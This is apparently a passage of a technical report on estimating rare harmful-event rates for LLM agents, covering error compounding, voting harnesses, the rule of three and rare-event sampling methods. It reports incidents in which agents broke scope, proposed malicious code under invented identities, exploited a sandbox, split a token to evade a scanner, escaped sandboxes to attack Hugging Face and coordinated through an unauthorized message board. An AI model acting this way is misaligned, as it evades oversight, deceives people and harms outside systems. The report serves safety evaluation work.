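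Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, has applied the baseline formula to LLM text. LLMs are autoregressive, meaning they choose each token after reading the ones before it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. In posts that Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun adds that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides present a different kind of model as the better path.

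*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts LeCun's concession that independent errors are a strong assumption. But LeCun's argument doesn't need independence. Suppose that after every history, the next token has at least a chance c > 0 of introducing an error the model can't undo. The proof of the cap, with the inequality reversed, then shows that the chance of a correct answer is at most (1 − c)^n. So the dispute is about whether such a minimum exists.

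The replies mostly concern whether a model can recover from its errors. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors are independent and irreversible when a verifier guides the model. A model with recoverable errors might fit the data better. Lex Fridman, who interviewed LeCun, suggested that training might pull the text back toward the truth. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that text unlike the training data can still be coherent and true.

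Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that writing token by token reduces reliability, but at a rate that differs between tasks because it depends on how strongly the answer's tokens are correlated.

In the three-state chain with a 20% recovery rate, the hazard levelled off at 0.55% per step, so recovery slowed the exponential decline in survival but didn't stop it. Survival avoids exponential decline only if the hazard of an irreparable error keeps falling as the run gets longer.

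A model can give long correct answers even if its error rate per token, e, is constant. For example, a model that gets half of its 10,000-token answers right could have a constant e of 0.007%. Testing whether e is constant requires success rates on the same kind of task at several lengths. LeCun's premise is more plausible for harmful actions than for text, because many harmful actions can't be undone.

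### Checks and votes

An agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. Suppose a program checks each step before it takes effect, never rejects a correct one, and makes the agent retry when it finds an error. The chance of an error-free run rises to 36% if the program misses one error in ten, and to 90% if it misses one in a hundred.

When no program can check a step, the harness can ask for several answers and take the majority. With three independent votes, the majority is wrong only if at least two votes are. In the worst case, in which wrong votes always agree, this has probability

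3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%

Suppose three voters each make an error at 1% of steps, and the majority answer is used. If their errors are independent, a run of 1,000 steps has a 74% chance of no error. But the errors may not be independent. If a fifth of each voter's errors are shared, so that all three give the same wrong answer at 0.2% of steps, the chance falls to about 11%.

| Votes per step | Independent errors | A fifth of errors shared |
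|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 11% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 13.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 13.5% |

Extra votes remove only the errors that voters don't share. If voters share an error on 0.2% of steps, no number of votes can raise the success rate of a 1,000-step run above 0.998^1000, or 13.5%.

The three layers in Bensalem and colleagues' design must all hold. If they tend to fail in the same runs, fewer runs contain a failure than if they failed independently, so assuming independence overstates the risk. An error gets through a vote only when several voters fail together. Shared errors make this more likely, so assuming independence understates the risk. Using different models as voters may help, but Bensalem and colleagues point out that leading LLMs share much of their training data.

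The harness has to collect the votes before anything happens. Three voters that each send a payment pay three times.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They cite earlier experiments in which reasoning models wrote out whole solutions and almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

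The MAKER system makes separate LLM calls for each move. Each call receives the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position, but none of the earlier reasoning. It returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, the right answer wins with probability

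1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Swapping right and wrong votes in any sequence where the right answer wins gives a sequence where the wrong answer wins. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones and the swapped sequence has k more wrong votes than right ones, so the swapped sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely. The formula follows because the chances of the right answer winning and the wrong answer winning add up to 1.

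With a 1% error rate over 1,000 steps, requiring a two-vote lead, as MAKER does, gives a 90% chance of no error, compared with 74% for a majority of three. Both rules usually stop after two votes. When the first two votes disagree, one more vote decides under the majority rule, while MAKER needs at least two more.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, a lead of two gives a 35% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle without an error, and a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance.

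Meyerson and colleagues first estimated error rates on random samples of steps. Small models did about as well as more advanced reasoning models, and the rates stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a lead of three, and the full run contained no errors.

It was one run, and a single success shows only that the success rate is at least 5%, at 95% confidence. The evidence for a higher rate is the measured error rates and the votes, which settled nearly all steps within a few rounds.

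The votes also showed that errors weren't fully independent. In a preliminary test, two sets of answers to the same 10,000 steps had no errors in common, but in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong at more steps than expected if errors were independent. MAKER reduces the problem by discarding answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

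Step 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that the paper prints, the model read one peg upside down, taking the bottom disk for the top one. The right answer eventually won. But if the right answer had a 40% chance per vote and a wrong one had 60%, voting until one answer led by three would pick the right one only 23% of the time. The whole run could then succeed at most 23% of the time, however well the other million steps went. A random sample of 10,000 steps would have a 99% chance of missing that step.

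Isolating the steps also makes the two bounds measurable. Each position in this puzzle has one correct next move, and each call receives only the position and the previous move. Until an error occurs, each step has exactly one possible input. An analyst could in principle measure the failure rate on each of the 1,048,575 inputs, then find the sum and the maximum. For an agent that reads its whole history, the number of possible inputs grows with every step.

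### Which tasks can be split and checked

The isolation works because the next move depends only on the current position. *LEAD* (2026) uses this isolation as a baseline on the same puzzle and on Checkers Jumping, where two blocks of coloured pieces swap sides of a board and the current position is also enough to choose the next move. Copying appointments into a calendar is similar, since each entry depends on only one line of the list. But in a long email negotiation, the next message may depend on a remark made weeks ago, and a summary that omits the remark will mislead every voter.

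The steps also have to be small. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time gets a 100-move answer entirely right only 37% of the time. Long answers rarely match each other, so none builds up a lead. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

In MAKER's main experiment, the strategy in the prompt determined every move, so the model did not have to plan. Meyerson and colleagues leave planning to future work, apart from one early experiment in which LLM calls also voted on how to split a problem. This method solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and 95% of those with six digits. These problems have a single right answer, which makes the votes easy to compare.

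More than half of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined began with a fault in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping. Voters who all receive the same faulty plan will mostly choose the same faulty step.

For the travel agent, voting works well for entering the dates and names in the booking form, and a program can check the total against the €400 limit. Voting works less well for choosing between two hotels, because sensible voters may disagree. If the traveller wrote "Friday" but meant Friday of the following week, the voters would probably all agree on the wrong date.

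## Bounding harmful events that tests seldom show

Checks and votes can make a harmful event so rare that a test of several hundred runs contains none, even if its true rate is above zero. Such a test still gives an upper bound on the true rate, and that bound depends on the number of independent trials.

### The rule of three

The earlier 95% bound of about 3/n on the chance of meeting a new conversation state applies to harmful events too. If the n trials are independent and each has probability p of harm, the exact bound comes from solving for p:

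(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3/n approximation works because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. The approximation is slightly too high for small tests. After ten clean runs, the exact bound is 26%, while the approximation gives 30%. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one event occurs in the test, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n, and with two events it is about 6.3/n.

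The 95% confidence level describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound. If the true rate is 1%, about one in twenty tests of 300 runs will be clean, meaning they show no harmful events, by luck. The 95% no longer holds if an analyst repeats the test until a batch comes out clean. At the same 1% rate, the chance of at least one clean batch is about 50% after 14 batches. The bound has to use all the runs of the same agent, including those from the failed batches.

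The 3/n bound also assumes that reviewers would notice every harmful run. If they catch only half, a test of n runs with no harm found gives a bound of 6/n, so showing a rate below 1% takes 600 runs instead of 300.

### Steps and whole runs

Suppose an operator wants to show that an agent causes harm in fewer than 1% of its 10,000-step runs. If the hazard is constant, it must be below about one in a million per step. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3 million steps without harm.

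Three million steps make up 300 runs of 10,000 steps, and 300 clean runs are enough to put the risk per run below 1%. Counting steps gives the same bound as counting runs because, with a hazard of λ per step, the chance that n runs of T steps are all clean is (1 − λ)^(nT), which equals ((1 − λ)^T)^n.

Counting the steps in 300 runs as three million separate trials makes the same data look like much stronger evidence. Counting runs is safer, because the bound then holds no matter how the steps within a run affect each other. The runs still have to be independent and resemble future runs.

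Step counts are useful when the test runs are shorter than the runs whose risk the analyst wants to estimate. At the pace of the agent that renamed itself, a 10,000-step run takes about 37 hours, and 300 such runs take about 11,000 hours of agent time. The analyst may prefer shorter runs because they are easier to set up and review.

| Clean test | Steps | Bound that needs no assumption about later steps | Bound for a 10,000-step run if the hazard is constant |
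|---|---|---|---|
| 300 runs of 10,000 steps | 3 million | 1% over 10,000 steps | 1% |
| 3,000 runs of 1,000 steps | 3 million | 0.1% over 1,000 steps | 1% |
| 30,000 runs of 100 steps | 3 million | 0.01% over 100 steps | 1% |

Only the first test supports the figure in the last column without extrapolating. The other two would miss a late rise in the hazard like the one described earlier. If the hazard rose from zero to one in a thousand per step after step 1,000, the agent would always pass those two tests but cause harm in 99.99% of its 10,000-step runs.

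### Why steps are not independent trials

Steps in the same run share a task, prompt, environment and earlier context. If an agent has copied 5,000 appointments without trying anything prohibited, watching it copy 5,000 more in that run adds little new information.

Suppose 5% of tasks are impossible, and the agent always causes harm on these within 10,000 steps and never on the others. A test of 30 tasks, each run for 100,000 steps, has a 21% chance of showing no harm. If it shows none, an analyst who calculates a bound from the 3 million steps would claim that a 10,000-step run causes harm less than 1% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. The 30 runs support a bound of only about 10%. Running each task for longer doesn't tighten this bound, because whether the test shows harm depends on which tasks it includes.

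When harmful actions do occur, they tend to come several to a run. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on simulated computer networks that they had to break into. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 runs on two such networks, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. If the 19 actions had fallen on runs independently and at random, the expected number of runs with at least one would have been

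122 × (1 − (1 − 1/122)^19) ≈ 18

Some of the clustering comes from differences between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. But the Mythos 5 actions were also clustered. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, while 17 independent actions would have occurred in about 14.

One sustained effort produced most of the actions. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a diagram from the institute's technical paper that shows one agent's actions over 34.5 hours. The agent searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the task. It proposed a malicious code change, emailed the project's maintainers under invented names, and left a fake message for other AI agents to read. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent used a second account to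 pose as an independent reviewer. Each later action followed from the first, so counting them as separate trials would overstate the evidence.

The number of affected runs is a better basis for a rate.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11%–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5%–14% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0%–8% |
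| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5%–14% |

The overall 8.2% applies to no particular agent. With more runs of Mythos 5 and fewer of the others, it would have been higher.

Even the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If such links halved the independent information in the test, the interval for all runs would widen to roughly 3.6%–18%. Giving each run its own copy of the environment prevents such links, but copying a website the tester controls doesn't stop agents from meeting on the real internet.

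The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and deliberately left internet access open. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. Agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The interval covers only the chance variation from repeating the same test.

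The attempts in the 10 runs did not succeed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, in part because a maintainer refused the malicious change. In Bouke's terms, the test estimates how often agents attempt an out-of-scope action better than how often an attempt takes effect. With no harm in 10 affected runs, the chance that such a run ends in harm could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. That bound also assumes that maintainers stay as alert as this one was.

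### Very low failure rates

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants met these limits long before AI agents. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer who starts with no useful knowledge can conclude from failure-free operation. Treat every failure rate λ as equally plausible beforehand. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of a further time t without failure is the average of e^(−λt) over that density:

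∫₀^∞ t₀e^(−λt₀) × e^(−λt) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. The same formula applies approximately when counting runs instead of hours. After 300 clean runs, there is a 50% chance that the next 300 are all clean and a 9% chance that the next 3,000 are. An operator who wants a 99% chance of no harm in the next 10,000 runs needs 990,000 clean runs first.

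Aviation has used a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how much testing it would take to measure such a rate. A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight means an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so seeing a single failure would take about 1.1 million years on average with one test machine, or 114 years with 10,000. They also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because no feasible test can show that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

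Agents are easier to copy than flight computers, so a large developer could do 10,000 test runs in parallel. If none of them produces a harmful event, the rule of three puts the rate of such events below 0.03% per run with 95% confidence. An agent that makes a million runs a day could still cause up to 300 harmful events a day on average.

To get a lower bound, an analyst needs evidence from outside the test, such as a review of the harness. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which uses such evidence with as few assumptions as possible. An expert states only a confidence, 1 − x, that the failure probability is at most y. Many probability distributions fit this belief, and the method takes the one that gives the worst result.

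Before any testing, the worst case puts probability 1 − x on a failure rate of exactly y and probability x on certain failure. The chance of failure on the next trial is then at most

x + y − xy

An expert who is 90% sure that harm occurs in at most one run in 10,000 can only claim that the chance of harm in the next run is at most about 10%. Nearly all of that 10% comes from the expert's doubt. To claim at most one in a thousand, the expert would need a doubt smaller than one in a thousand.

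Clean runs rule out the case of certain failure, so the worst case moves the doubtful 10% to some lower failure rate p, high enough to matter but low enough to have escaped the test. After n clean runs, the chance of harm in the next run is at most the largest value, over all p above y, of

(x × p(1 − p)^n + (1 − x) × y(1 − y)^n) / (x(1 − p)^n + (1 − x)(1 − y)^n)

For the same expert this gives:

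| Clean runs | Rule of three, 95% upper bound on the rate | Worst-case chance of harm in the next run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bound | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.014% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.010% |

The last two columns measure different things, but comparing them shows how much the result depends on the expert's belief. If the expert were only 50% sure, the figure after 1,000 clean runs would be 0.038% instead of 0.014%. The worst case never falls below y, here 0.01%, however many runs are clean, because the method does not assume the agent is better than the expert claims.

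For an LLM agent, the belief is hard to justify. As with caps on the failure rate per step, an engineer can more easily justify a figure for the harness than for how often a new model will try to deceive someone, and a belief about one model may not apply to the next.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In a plain test, each run shows only whether the harmful event occurred. Several newer methods get more information from each run by using the model's output probabilities.

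*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the risk of each prompt by its elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 will usually count as harmless in a test that tries it once, but its elicitation probability is 1%.

The method then has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a sample and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p).
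2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts then lowers −ln p from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If the line holds, each further tenfold increase in prompts divides −ln p by 1.5 again. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then have an elicitation probability of about 4.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%.

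Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the scores. They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. The average absolute error of those forecasts was five percentage points.

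Forecasts within a factor of ten are useful for deciding whether to worry, but they aren't bounds. The line is fitted to only ten prompts, so a different sample can change it. The method also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. An attacker who adapts to the model breaks that assumption, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

### Sampling from a less safe version

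Importance sampling measures a rare event by making it common and then correcting for the change. If an altered model q produces an output more often than the original model p, each occurrence counts for less, by the ratio of the two probabilities:

estimated probability = average over the samples of (event happened: 1 or 0) × p(output)/q(output)

Suppose the original model causes the event in one output in a million and the altered model in one in five. If the altered model made every harmful output more likely by the same factor, each would have a weight of 0.000005. About 100 of 500 samples from the altered model would contain the event, and the estimated probability under the original model would be 100 × 0.000005/500, or one in a million. With 500 samples from the original model, the chance of seeing the event at least once would be about 0.05%.

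Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, create the altered model by training a copy of the original. They define the event as a yes-or-no property of a finished output, then choose a measurable stand-in for progress towards it, such as the probability the model gives to a particular word. Training raises that score and penalizes the copy for drifting from the original. As the copy produces the event more often, the program adjusts the penalty so that a few outputs don't dominate the weights. They then draw fresh samples from the trained copy and weight them.

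The method was tested on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with probabilities down to about one in a billion. For single words with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token outputs of GPT-2 Small, it needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts. Direct sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, the method used on average more than 800 times less computation for such events at every output length tested. For common events, it used more computation than direct sampling, about 60 times more for one combination of words with a probability of 0.26%.

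The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces some of the harmful outputs. Suppose the event can happen in two ways that are equally likely under the original model, and training makes only one of them common. Most estimates will then be about half the true value. If the event happens the second way in one of every 100,000 samples from the altered model, it will appear that way in about 0.5% of tests with 500 samples, and one appearance will raise the estimate to about 100 times the true value. The estimate is right on average, but nearly every test understates the risk. The weights in those tests can't show the problem, because they cover only the outputs that were sampled.

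Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use two existing versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after, so they don't need to train a copy. They cite a 2025 evaluation in which a model trained not to scheme misgraded none of 2,800 samples. By the rule of three, that result only puts the rate below about 0.1%. ALE measures such rates in three steps.

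It first amplifies the failure. At each token, the program compares the two versions' probabilities and moves further in the direction that leads from the safer version to the less safe one:

log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) + a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1

With α = −1 this is the safety-trained model, and with α = 0 it is the model before that training. Values above 0 give models less safe than either.

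The second step finds a good value of α. The program generates outputs at many values, without labelling them safe or unsafe, and measures how much each model differs from the original. It uses these measurements to estimate the range where the logarithm of the failure rate rises linearly, before failures become so common that the curve flattens.

Only the last step needs labels. The analyst labels about 1,000 outputs at the chosen α and uses them to estimate both the failure rate there and the slope of the line. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so the slope of its logarithm equals the average rate at which the log-probabilities of sampled failures rise with α.

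In one example, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12.1%) failed at α = 4.5. If the slope were 1.6, the rate for the safety-trained model would be 12.1% × e^(−1.6 × 5.5), or about 1 in 55,000. A slope of 1.4 would triple that rate, so a small error in the slope can change the estimate substantially.

The estimates came within a factor of three of direct counts for 37 of 41 targets, with rates down to about 1 in 100,000. One was about eight times too low. Reichherzer and colleagues also calculated an importance-sampling estimate from the same outputs. It was often more accurate for simple failures, but it could be about 75 times too low on longer code, because the amplified model almost never wrote the kind of faulty program the real model wrote. The method needs the full token probabilities of both versions, which outside testers of a commercial model usually don't have.

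*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It starts from one finished text, cuts it partway through and has the model rewrite the rest. A rule accepts or rejects each rewrite so that the process favours unusual texts in a known way. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues used the method to find hard-to-read stories among the outputs of a small model trained on children's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own events, it worked for moderately rare ones but never produced an event with a probability below about 1 in 100,000.

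### Multiplying the stages of a rare event

Subset simulation, a method from structural engineering, splits a rare event into a series of nested, more common ones. Suppose harm requires an agent to find a password, then try it, then get past a check. If 10% of runs find the password, 5% of those try it, and 2% of those get through, the probability of harm is

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001

The analyst runs the agent 1,000 times, saves copies of the runs that found a password, starts a total of 1,000 new runs from those copies, and does the same at the next stage. These 3,000 partial runs would produce about 100, 50 and 20 successes at the three stages. Getting 20 final-stage successes from complete runs would take about 200,000 runs. However, all the continued runs trace back to the same 100 or so saved copies, so they are less informative than independent runs. Multiplying the stages' success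 rates also misses any route that skips a stage, such as a colleague emailing the agent the password.

The method usually needs a handmade score for how close a case is to failure. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the score from examples of past failures, using a neural network's internal representations. It keeps the 10% of cases nearest to the failures, generates more cases like them, and repeats until it reaches the failure region. With 20,000 samples per stage, estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about 100,000 samples, while direct sampling needs about 10 million for 10% precision.

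On an image classifier with a true error rate of 0.40%, SCARCE's estimates were almost exact, while standard subset simulation gave 0.96%. The second test used dialogues of up to 20 turns in which one LLM tried to get another to break its rules. SCARCE's average error was 2.6%, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the test can't confirm that SCARCE is that accurate. When the attack style changed, SCARCE's error was about 42% unless it was recalibrated.

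SCARCE has a mathematical guarantee that, with 95% confidence, its estimate is at most 20 times the probability it targets, but a safety case needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below that probability. If the estimate is 1 in 10,000, the true value is probably at least 1 in 200,000, but it could be 1 in 100 without violating the guarantee. The proof also assumes that the estimates at each stage aren't too high on average.

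### From prompts to agents

| Method | What researchers tested it on | Agent acting in a changing environment |
|---|---|---|
| Tail extrapolation | Single prompts and multiple-choice questions | No |
| Importance sampling with a trained copy | Fixed prompts, outputs of 10 to 50 tokens | No |
| Amplify, Locate, Estimate | Fixed prompts, short pieces of code | No |
| Rewriting finished texts | Short stories from a fixed prompt | No |
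| Subset simulation | Images, and attack dialogues of up to 20 turns | No |

The dialogues most resemble an agent's work because each turn depends on earlier ones, but the model uses no tools and changes no outside systems.

Importance sampling can in principle be applied to an agent's runs. It weights each trajectory by the ratio of its probabilities under two versions of the agent. Each probability is the product of the probabilities of the agent's outputs and of the environment's responses. If the environment responds in the same way to both versions, its factors cancel, and the weight depends only on what the agent wrote. But the weight is still a product over all the agent's tokens, and a factor of 1.01 per token multiplies to 1.6 over 50 tokens and to about 10^86 over 20,000. Over long runs, a few samples would carry nearly all the weight unless the two versions hardly differed, in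 which case the event would stay rare in the samples. The environment also has to start each run in the same condition, which the agents in AISI's tests prevented by leaving accounts and messages for each other.

All of these methods, like the rule of three, require a definition of the harmful event before they start. AISI's tests show how much the result depends on that definition. The agents explored their sandbox, the sealed-off environment they ran in, but none tried to break out. An analyst who had defined harm as an attempted escape would have counted zero events in 122 runs and, by the rule of three, reported a rate below 2.4%. But in 10 of those runs, agents targeted people and systems on the live internet without leaving the sandbox. The first sign was a security alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

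A broader definition, such as any contact with an outside system, would have caught all ten runs. But it would also have flagged ordinary downloads, because AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools. Someone would then have had to read each flagged run to decide which were harmful.

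## Carrying a bound over to longer runs, many copies and deployment

A bound from 300 clean runs applies to the next run only if that run comes from the same process, with the same model, tools, permissions, tasks and budget. Deployment usually changes several of these. It also multiplies the exposure, because an operator who tested one agent may start a hundred copies of it.

### What has to stay the same

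A new model version can be worse than the one before. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release about a month after GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explains that the newer model was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. An operator who applied the older model's bound to the newer one would have been too optimistic, by an unknown amount.

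A newer model can also get past an environment that stopped its predecessors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack. The public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so it could post there. Earlier models had given up on that part, so tests with them would have given an estimate close to zero for b, the chance that an out-of-scope attempt takes effect, in this sandbox.

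Rules for single steps can fail in a similar way. When a scanner blocked a message containing an access token, the same model split the token in two, disguised the halves and put them back together later. A bound on the chance that any one message contains a whole token would have held without stopping the agent from using the token.

Tools and permissions matter at least as much as the model. Bouke cites one study in which agents broke the rules in up to 85% of runs when they had tools and in none when they could only write text. In another, with 1,200 runs, 55% of the runs in which the agent's restrictions had weakened and it had an opportunity to break them had an out-of-scope effect. When one or both conditions were missing, the rate was 0% to 9.3%. The rate was 87% when the harness shortened the agent's context and left the restrictions out. A twenty-step test might never fill the context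 and trigger that kind of shortening, but a thousand-step run might trigger it many times.

Agents are sometimes safer in deployment than in testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when some of them escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI estimates that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during these tests can fall by a factor of more than 100 with the harness and system prompt of its public products. If an agent does harm in 5% of test runs without those protections, dividing by 100 gives a forecast of 0.05% with them. OpenAI describes its experiments on this as preliminary. Establishing 0.05% as an upper bound would take about 6,000 runs without harm, with the protections in place.

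The task mix is easier to correct for if the analyst has a separate figure for each type of task. The agent in the earlier example had a 3.8% risk with no step limit on tasks it could complete and a 17% risk on impossible ones. If 2% of test tasks are impossible, its average risk is 4.1%. If 20% of the tasks in deployment are impossible, the same agent's average risk is 6.4%. An operator who can't predict the mix has to use the figure for the worst type, 17%.

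Increasing a model's reasoning effort, which determines how much it may think before it answers, can raise the risk from about zero to several percent. OpenAI ran its agents at several effort levels, some far above those in its public products, and charted how often agents at each level joined the unauthorized message board through which they coordinated. Bouke reads the chart as about zero at the three lowest of seven settings, rising steadily to about 7% at the highest. A thousand clean runs at a low setting would give a bound of 0.3%, less than a twentieth of the rate at the highest. Scaling up the low-effort rate in proportion to effort wouldn't help, since the observed rate would be zero. These readings come from a chart of agents that often faced impossible tasks, so they don't predict a rate for other work, but they show that a test has to include the highest setting the operator will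 allow.

An agent that can see its step budget may behave differently under a different one. Bouke notes that the estimate stays valid for the budget used in the test, so an operator who plans to show the agent its remaining steps should also show them during testing and use the deployment budget.

### Extending the budget in stages

OpenAI's existing evaluations, designed for shorter runs, missed failures in its long-running model. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs. It paused internal access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to keep track of instructions, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session. It then restored limited access.

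An operator can do something similar with numbers by raising the budget in stages. Suppose the budget goes from 100 steps to 200, then 400, then 800, and the operator wants a total risk below 1% for an 800-step run. By the sum bound, it is enough to show that the risk in each of the four stretches is below 0.25%. For 95% confidence in all four results together, each one needs 98.75% confidence, because the chances of being wrong also add up. That takes

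ln(1/0.0125) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,750

clean runs that enter each stretch. If only half of the runs last beyond 400 steps, the operator has to start 3,500 runs to get enough data on the last stretch.

While these runs are under way, the operator has no bound for the new stretch, so a person or a monitor must be able to stop them. If the monitor halts some runs, the result applies only to the agent with its monitor, so the bound would not cover the agent if the monitor were later removed.

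### Many copies of one agent

Let F be the chance that one run causes harm, and let an operator start N copies. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one causes harm is

1 − (1 − F)^N

With F = 1% and N = 100, this is 63%. Without independence, the analyst can only say that the chance lies between F and the smaller of 1 and N × F, which here means between 1% and 100%. It can't be less than F, because one copy alone has that risk, or more than N × F, by the sum bound.

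The average number of harmful runs is N × F, which equals one in every case. The cases differ in whether the harm comes in many small incidents or a few large ones.

| How 100 copies with a 1% risk each cause harm | Chance of at least one harmful run | Average number of harmful runs when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| All together or not at all | 1% | 100 |
| In ten groups of ten, each group all together or not at all | 9.6% | 10.5 |
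| Independently | 63% | 1.6 |
| Never two at once | 100% | 1 |

An operator who wants to avoid even one incident should plan for the last row. If a hundred simultaneous incidents would be much worse than a hundred separate ones, the first row is the dangerous one, even though its 1% looks good.

Bouke warns that keeping copies from communicating doesn't make them independent, because they may still share a model, an environment or a difficult task. If the 1% comes from a payment server that times out for every copy, the copies will fail together.

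Many short runs also can't substitute for one long run with the same total number of steps. The agent that had a 0.97% risk over 11 steps has a 9.3% risk over ten independent runs of that length. In a single run with a budget of 110 steps, its risk is 3.6%, because it usually finishes or stops long before step 110. The two risks would be equal if the ten copies had the same constant rates and all halted as soon as any one finished, stopped or caused harm.

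### When copies share what they find

The range from F to N × F assumes that F is the risk of a copy running alongside the others. If F was measured on isolated agents, it may be the wrong number, as the Hugging Face incident suggests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

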